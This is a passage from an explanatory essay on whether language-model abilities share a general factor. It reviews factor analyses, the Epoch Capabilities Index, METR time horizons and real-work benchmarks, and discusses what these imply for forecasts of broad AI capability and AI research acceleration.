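| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation, so language models look more uniform than people. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that a benchmark with hundreds of questions measures a model very reliably, and that a model doesn't get tired or distracted. Their tests were also quite alike: none was spatial, several of the mathematics scores came from the same pool of questions, and the scores on US history and European history correlated at 0.97. They removed near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models, but the 591 they analyzed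 still aren't fully independent, because many open models are modified versions of others.

In the earliest of these analyses, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found instead that three factors fitted the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, next-token prediction and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variation. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at next-token prediction.

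The three factors still correlated with one another, and with so few models the statistical fit was poor. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1, while every other model scored about 1 or less. The evidence for three separate abilities is therefore fairly weak. But the 66% and 90% figures aren't fixed properties of language models either, because the result depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

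Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers only benchmarks created since 2023, which include games, video and computer use as well as exam questions. The first component, general capability, captures only about half of the variation in scores. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated them from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

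Krakauer also asks whether the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models have become more specialised, but the second figure comes from only four models, as he acknowledges. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component had to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. Correlations also shrink when the best models all score close to the maximum, because their scores then hardly differ.

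### How the Epoch index works

The analyses above need models that took the same tests, which becomes a problem over longer periods. GPT-2 would score zero on research mathematics, and a 2026 model would get nearly everything right on a 2019 benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links old and new benchmarks through models that took both. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, so that

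$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the real scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73% and one half a unit below it 27%. The slope is higher for benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then changes the score a lot.

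Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models, which is a good fit for a single number per model. The method assumes from the start that capability has only one dimension, so the existence of the index is not evidence for that assumption.

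Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixes, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

Epoch also publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores can't show that mathematics has improved as fast as everything else, because the method rescales each field to match the general index.

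### Why correlation doesn't show transfer

Scores on two benchmarks can rise together across models even when training for one does not improve the other. Suppose a company trains its models separately on mathematics and on coding, and practice in one does not help with the other. If its 2023 model scores 40% on both, its 2024 model 60% and its 2025 model 80%, the scores correlate perfectly, and a principal component analysis finds a single general factor that explains all the variance.

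Epoch AI calls a world "contingent" if developers work on each ability separately and the abilities improve together because customers want all of them. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it makes a model better at everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The second principal component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world, in which models are good at many tasks because developers worked on each of them, rather than because of one underlying ability. Models that score high on this component are good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and if that work had raised one underlying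 ability, Claude should have become just as exceptional at mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch doesn't regard it as strong evidence.

Model size is another common cause of correlated benchmark scores. Children aged 4 to 12 with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, but the correlation would mostly disappear among children in the same school year. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in language models is likewise largely a stand-in for size. He fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, which determine its scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on the first principal components did.

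Size can't be the whole explanation, since Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, and scores rose much more slowly beyond about 10 billion parameters. Models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training text. Ruan and colleagues found a much closer relation with training compute, but only within model families.

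The factor can be real even if it mostly reflects scale. A larger model may be better at law and at programming because size helps with both. This would be good evidence that scaling produces broad improvement, but it wouldn't show whether training on programming helps with law. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the training on programming. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same mathematics training raised some of a model's other scores and lowered others.

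The general factor is still useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmark scores to predict how well models would do as agents on multi-step tasks. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's results. Programming ability contributed most to the predictions, so they depended on more than the overall score. Such predictions should hold as long as developers keep improving the same mixture of abilities, but they could fail for a model trained very differently.

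Epoch AI suggests testing the deep view with a benchmark of an unusual task that no developer has trained for. If the general factor predicted scores on it, a shared ability would be more likely. But outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

### Time horizons in different fields

A correlation shows whether two abilities rise together across models, but not how high each one is. METR tries to measure the level with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve of roughly the form

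$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls with length. For a model with a horizon of 100 minutes and $\beta = 1$, the chance of success is 67% on a 50-minute task and 33% on a 200-minute task. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

METR's horizons are closely related to the Epoch index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. A score based mostly on short questions therefore predicts fairly well how models do on METR's longer tasks.

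METR's main tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in other fields.

| Field | Horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
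| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | Doubling about every 20 months |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in software could handle computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. With horizons doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, the ratio between them will stay the same.

METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy. The time a person needs also reflects difficulty for a model differently from field to field. For example, finding the right button takes a person seconds but may be hard for a model. The absolute figures are long out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR still expects horizons on economically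 valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Abilities reported as by-products

Developers know what they trained a model to do, so they could notice transfer that outsiders cannot. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software security flaws, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

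If a model reports a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can check whether the flaw is real, so the ability can be confirmed from outside Anthropic. Outsiders can't verify where the ability came from, because Anthropic has not published the training data and practice tasks. Even if the statement is accurate, the ability may not be far from what the model was trained on. A programmer looking for a mistake to fix does much of the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit, and public code and text contain many descriptions of past flaws. To show that general training was enough, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without security material and test it.

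*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares general models with a system built for one purpose. That system, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave it extra reinforcement learning on programming and wrote a procedure for it to generate many candidate programs, group similar ones and choose which to submit. It finished in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules, and reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI let it submit far more programs than the rules allow.

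An early version of o3, the next model, reached the gold-medal standard within the normal limits and without the hand-written procedure. It sometimes checked the answers of its faster program by writing a slow but simple one, a strategy nobody had built into the software around it. OpenAI estimated its rating on the contest site Codeforces at 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi.

This is good evidence that a more capable model can make hand-designed strategies unnecessary. But o3 also practised programming, so the result isn't evidence that a model can become good at programming by training on something else. The two systems also had different amounts of training. A specialised version of o3 might have beaten the general one, and companies still release specialised models, such as OpenAI's Codex series for coding. The contest problems are public, so outsiders can test released models on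 them, but they can't determine how much of o3's training consisted of similar problems.

### Work that people are paid for

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval (2025) are closer to ordinary jobs than those in most benchmarks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other people from the same occupation compared the model's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which. When the test came out in September, graders rated the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

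The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared a month after GDPval and produced very different results. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so this figure is useful for comparison with GDPval results from that time but not as an estimate of what agents can do now.

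Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. GDPval gives the model a defined task, the material it needs and a single result to produce. A freelance project often has several parts, and one unusable file can make the whole delivery unacceptable, so the risk of failure grows with each part, as it does with each step in other long tasks. The Remote Labor Index also includes a lot of visual work, and METR's comparison suggests that models are much weaker when they have to work from what's on a screen.

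Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that is even harder to specify. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the original researchers graded what they produced. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

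The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code and ran all the experiments without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. These models were among the strongest available in July 2026, so outdated technology doesn't explain the failure.

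However, two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues describe the evidence as early. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach, though they were also the people best able to spot a superficial answer. It would help to know how often a competent researcher new to the topic would succeed in six days. If such researchers would rarely succeed, the agents' failure is weaker evidence that they lack abilities people have.

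### Strong tests and weak projects

The general factor is consistent with these failures because correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and complete 1%, 2% and 3% of freelance projects, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though every model fails at least 97% of the projects.

Training probably widens the difference, because developers use so much reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and a program can't easily check whether an experiment is worth running. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment. Such choices would matter much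 less if general progress fully improved every ability.

A test also gives the model most of the information it needs, while an employee relies on months of experience with a company's customers, code and earlier decisions. METR therefore compares its horizons to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in the same time. A software fault that takes a newcomer an eight-hour day to fix may take an employee who knows the company's software 20 minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could have an even chance of fixing it, but a fix would save the company only 20 minutes of that employee's time.

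## What the evidence implies for forecasts of broad capability

To do an accountant's job, an AI system would have to read invoices, operate accounting software, notice when a figure looks wrong and ask the client about it. A forecaster can estimate when AI systems will have each of these abilities, but a forecast for the whole job also depends on whether the abilities improve together.

### One curve or many

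If abilities improve together, a single number $C(t)$ can describe how capable AI systems are at time $t$, and each ability $i$ has a difficulty $D_i$. Systems gain ability $i$ when $C(t)$ passes $D_i$. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of this model. A forecaster who accepts it only has to extend the trend in $C$ and estimate the difficulty of the hardest ability needed for broad capability.

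If each ability needs its own training, each has its own curve and its own arrival date $T_i$. Systems can then do the whole job only at

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n),$$

the date when the slowest ability arrives, and progress on the other abilities is little help in predicting it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a historical example. Someone who looked at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

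Two forecasters can agree on how likely AI is to gain each ability a job needs and still disagree widely about whether it will gain them all. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and AI has an 80% chance of gaining each by 2030. If the abilities arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If they arrive together, it is 80%. Under independence, each ability would need a chance of almost 98% for the chance of having all ten to reach 80%. A forecaster who thinks independent and joint arrival equally likely would put the chance of having all ten at about 45%.

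Progress in different abilities is probably partly linked. Abilities that need separate training still depend on the same chips, investors and research methods, so a recession or a better algorithm would affect them all. But abilities that improve at the same rate can still reach a given level at different times. In METR's comparison of fields, computer use was about two years behind software, although both were growing at a similar rate. Even a forecaster who extrapolates one curve therefore has to consider which necessary ability is furthest behind.

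There is a reasonable case for extrapolating. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI progress has depended on a steady supply of new advances, which developers sustained by putting in exponentially more effort. According to the post, perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years massively broke the trend: deep learning at substantial scale and possibly generative pretraining. If that is right, a forecaster can predict the overall pace without knowing what the next advance will be. The argument is weaker for any one ability, because an advance may help some abilities much more than others.

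Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve, because a straight line and a curve that bends upwards can fit past scores about equally well yet differ widely three years later. In its study of four measures of progress, Epoch AI therefore fitted several curves and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

### A general learner or a set of services

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo described two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train systems for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate machine for each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, a system acquires skills in training that it can apply to new tasks with little or no further practice. His example of the second route is humans, whose brains evolved long before anyone did mathematics or ran a company. He expected the task-based route to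 work for many jobs but not for one like chief executive, because developers can't let a system run thousands of companies for years to learn which decisions work.

Eric Drexler argued for something closer to the task-based route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating text, designing a circuit or developing new services. Together, the services could do almost anything, although no single system would be a general agent. Each task would have its own curve of progress, but progress need not be slow, because the services that develop other services can speed up all of them.

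Drexler seems to have been largely wrong about the form AI products would take. The same model can now translate, write programs and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and OpenAI's general model o3 did better at competitive programming than a system the company had specialised for it. His account of how developers work has held up better. They still spend a great deal on training for particular kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training improved some of a model's other abilities and damaged others, which shows why developers might have to train for each kind of task.

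Ngo's argument about chief executives is hard to test, but the two NeurIPS research projects offer a limited test, because feedback on research is slow and success is hard to check. In mid-2026, agents could do all the engineering in those projects but still produced results that the original researchers rejected. This fits his claim that practice on short, checkable tasks is not enough for such work, and it provides no evidence that generalisation will soon supply the missing abilities.

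### Pretraining as the source of the rest

Jakub Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the abilities that later training draws out, a view close to the one-curve model. In his essay for OpenAI, he also says that research on pretraining could produce a run of discoveries as sudden as the recent one in mathematics, conceivably as soon as 2027. His reason is that deep learning has a long history of simple ideas that people missed for years. He acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which would slow the discoveries down.

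This forecast depends on skill in mathematics carrying over to AI research. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that there is a definite transfer, and pointed out that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. His example is evidence about people, though, and a mathematician who moves into AI research also brings years of general education and the ability to learn on the job, and perhaps was unusually able to begin with. The controlled experiments with language models found much patchier transfer from mathematics, but those models were small and Pachocki may have seen better evidence inside OpenAI.

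Even if Pachocki is right about where abilities come from, pretraining loss alone is not enough to forecast them. Since o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, nobody could have used the loss curve to predict when o3 would arrive.

### Doubts about how well models generalise

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more so. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

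Sutskever's comparison fits the contrast between excellent test scores and poor results on open-ended projects. It fits GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results less well, though he could answer that Astra, like the first student, may have practised many similar games.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer off the right path, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on it with probability

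$$(1-e)^n.$$

Reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens before they answer, and their accuracy usually improves. If a model had a 0.1% chance of error on each token and could never recover from a mistake, its chance of answering correctly would be about 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. But reasoning models often notice an error and go back.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system has to learn from video and other sensory data how the world responds to actions. The evidence from games and robots gives this argument more support. Gemini models did badly in SIMA 2's games without gameplay training, and robots still need large amounts of robot data. Yet Gemini's knowledge of language seemed to help SIMA 2 considerably, so pretraining on text can be useful even if it is not enough.

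In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to how people read METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. He points out that a time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds only half the time, that the tasks come from software development, and that much of the recent improvement may come from tools such as code interpreters. The result does not show that Mythos could do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new film and discuss its plot.

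The formula behind METR's horizons gives a rough idea of how much the 50% standard matters. With a slope $\beta$ of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 95% of 50-minute tasks and 99% of 10-minute tasks. If horizons double every four months and the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by eight months, and the 99% horizon trails it by a little over two years. Models would then still reach high reliability, but later. This assumes the formula holds at very high success rates, where a few badly written tasks could distort the results.

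Marcus's point about tools matters for anyone applying the software trend to other fields, because a program that runs and tests code helps greatly with programming but not with deciding whether a client is lying. It matters less for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, because the tools are part of the system.

### Covering the economy without wide transfer

Models might become broadly capable even if Sutskever is right. Developers could build a training environment for every valuable kind of work and train a single model on all of them. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, made a similar argument on Patel's podcast in May 2025. They said that even if research on algorithms stalled, office work is valuable enough to justify collecting data on one job after another, which could automate much of it within about five years.

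The costs don't rule out building a training environment for every kind of task. If the economy consisted of 10,000 kinds of task and a good environment for each cost $1 million, the total would be $10 billion. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A user might not be able to tell the resulting model from one that generalises well until they gave it a task that no environment covered.

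Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the same spending as a sign that AGI is not close. Whole companies build environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People can learn on the job, without rehearsing every piece of software they might one day use. He argues that if models will soon do the same, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

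He concedes that teaching a common skill once can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. A company might therefore build an Excel environment even if its model could learn Excel at work. Spending on such environments shows that developers expect the training to be worth the money, but not how badly their models would do without it.

Another reply is that developers don't need to cover the whole economy. They only need a system that can do AI research, which could then find a better way to learn. Forecasts would then only need to predict when AI can do AI research. Dwarkesh finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also notes that automating an AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so companies that build such skills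 in must expect to need them.

The plan also assumes that someone can reward the right behaviour in each environment, which is easy for a program with tests and difficult for a medical or legal judgement. In his Unsupervised Learning interview, Pachocki said he expects RL to bring improvements to such fields too. He thinks tasks that are hard to evaluate have a lot in common with long tasks. A year-long mathematics problem has a clear criterion of success, but it is unclear what to do on the first day, so a model that learns to judge partial progress on one kind of task may be able to do so on the other. He reported encouraging signs but no figures.

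Adding environments one at a time can also make a model worse in others. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL in one world, it got worse in the other three. Developers can reduce this by mixing many environments in the same training run. But they can't include a firm's private procedures or software that doesn't exist yet, so a model has to learn these in context, from what it finds while working. Pachocki expects in-context learning to improve a lot, and calls it more data-efficient than RL.

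### From loss to task scores

Forecasters who accept the one-curve model still have to predict particular abilities from a general measure. Developers can predict pretraining loss well from the number of parameters and the amount of data, but predicting task scores from loss is much less reliable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability that a model gives to the right answer improves fairly predictably with scale, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the few wrong options in the question. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with the remainder spread over text that isn't an option. It gets the question right. If a larger model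 gives them 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong, although the probability of the right answer has doubled. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores jumped, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

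These results are compatible with Ruan and colleagues' success in predicting GPT-4's performance from weaker models. They used other benchmark scores, which are closer to the target than loss is. Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks. If forecasts for 100 tasks each miss by about 10 points and the errors are unrelated, a forecast of the average misses by only about 1 point. So a forecaster can predict a general index accurately for years and still be badly wrong about the one ability a particular job requires.

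### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In August 2021, professional forecasters in a contest organised by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The best model scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier contests) expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

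Predictions about whole jobs have tended to err in the other direction, by expecting automation too soon. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and deal with unusual cases. The many-curve model predicts this pattern, in which AI acquires single abilities early and automates whole jobs late. Regulation, liability and habit also slow the adoption of capable systems, so late automation does not always mean that AI lacks an ability.

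*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes more detailed predictions. In it, AI speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had reached roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By November 2026, however, the scenario looked too slow on a different measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it had predicted that research speed would double in early 2027, but METR reported roughly that speedup at Anthropic a few months earlier.

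Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the *AI 2027* scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that the gap between forecasts and actual work is widening. His data are closer to actual jobs than any benchmark. But staff choose which tasks to give a model, and if they choose harder ones as models improve, measured success will rise more slowly than ability.

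The scenario may have overestimated progress on real tasks and underestimated the speed of model development. It is hard to grade as a whole because it predicted several trends, which have not moved together.

### Dates that depend on the definition

Panels often give very different dates for AGI because they are forecasting different things. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

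An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The difference of 69 years must come largely from how people imagine the two questions. They may picture tasks as a list of exercises, but when they think of occupations, they may picture a surgeon or a priest and look for the part that a machine can't do. The dates are also unstable, since the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

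The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. A single system can meet the first definition by passing a conversation test and two written tests and succeeding at an old video game. The second definition includes a harder conversation test and assembling a model car from instructions. Forecasters have put the second date years after the first, which makes sense if robotics is progressing more slowly. A broader definition adds abilities to the list in the earlier calculation. If each ability has an independent 80% chance, the chance of getting all of them falls from 51% for three abilities to 11% for ten.

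Companies' definitions can be broad as well. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, according to a second post from Redwood Research. Its definition included intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, so solving difficult problems in mathematics would not be enough. A forecast with a looser definition, such as AI that "most people would call intelligent", might have come true years ago.

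### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

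METR's estimate of 1.9 is imprecise, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because the company was catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later period look fast.

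METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes anything important by itself. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

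Outsiders can't check the attribution properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the report preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

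The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's data with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Forecasts based on these different estimates diverge over time. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year, it would rise by 57 points over the next two years at 1.9 times that rate and by 42 at 1.4 times.

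Another objection is that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months before Anthropic's. On this account, part of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is a gain OpenAI had already made. That would help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers. It would also mean the acceleration should fade, because a company can raise the share of its training compute that goes to RL tenfold, from 5% to 50%, but after that can at most double it. dprkay suspects the share is already too high to double.

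METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, because total compute can grow at a steady rate while more of it goes to RL. But METR also saw Anthropic's data on RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The pretraining losses that Jared Kaplan published for Anthropic's models also count against the objection, because they don't include any improvement from RL. They fell a little over twice as fast in 2026 as before, although that comparison rests on only a few models. A late start on RL may therefore explain some of the jump in scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

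### Why a faster index doesn't identify the next ability

A combined measure can speed up when only some of its parts do. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, five on coding and five on other skills such as legal reasoning, and each improves by 10 points a year. If the coding benchmarks start to improve by 30 points a year and the others continue at 10, the index rises twice as fast, but legal reasoning improves no faster than before.

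A total can grow at an accelerating rate when none of its parts does. Todd shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the overall rate rose largely because Anthropic made up more of the total. If this were the only cause, the acceleration would end once Anthropic's share could rise no further. A benchmark index could accelerate in a similar way if it gained new benchmarks in the fields where models improve fastest.

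METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR doesn't know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. Scores can also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that models' mathematics scores had not been rising much faster even as AI began to settle problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Most mathematics tests consist of questions with known answers, and a model that already gets nearly all of them right can't score much higher even if it improves.

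The abilities that matter most for a further acceleration are the ones models need for AI research, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters disagree about what those abilities would lead to. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical, even on that assumption.
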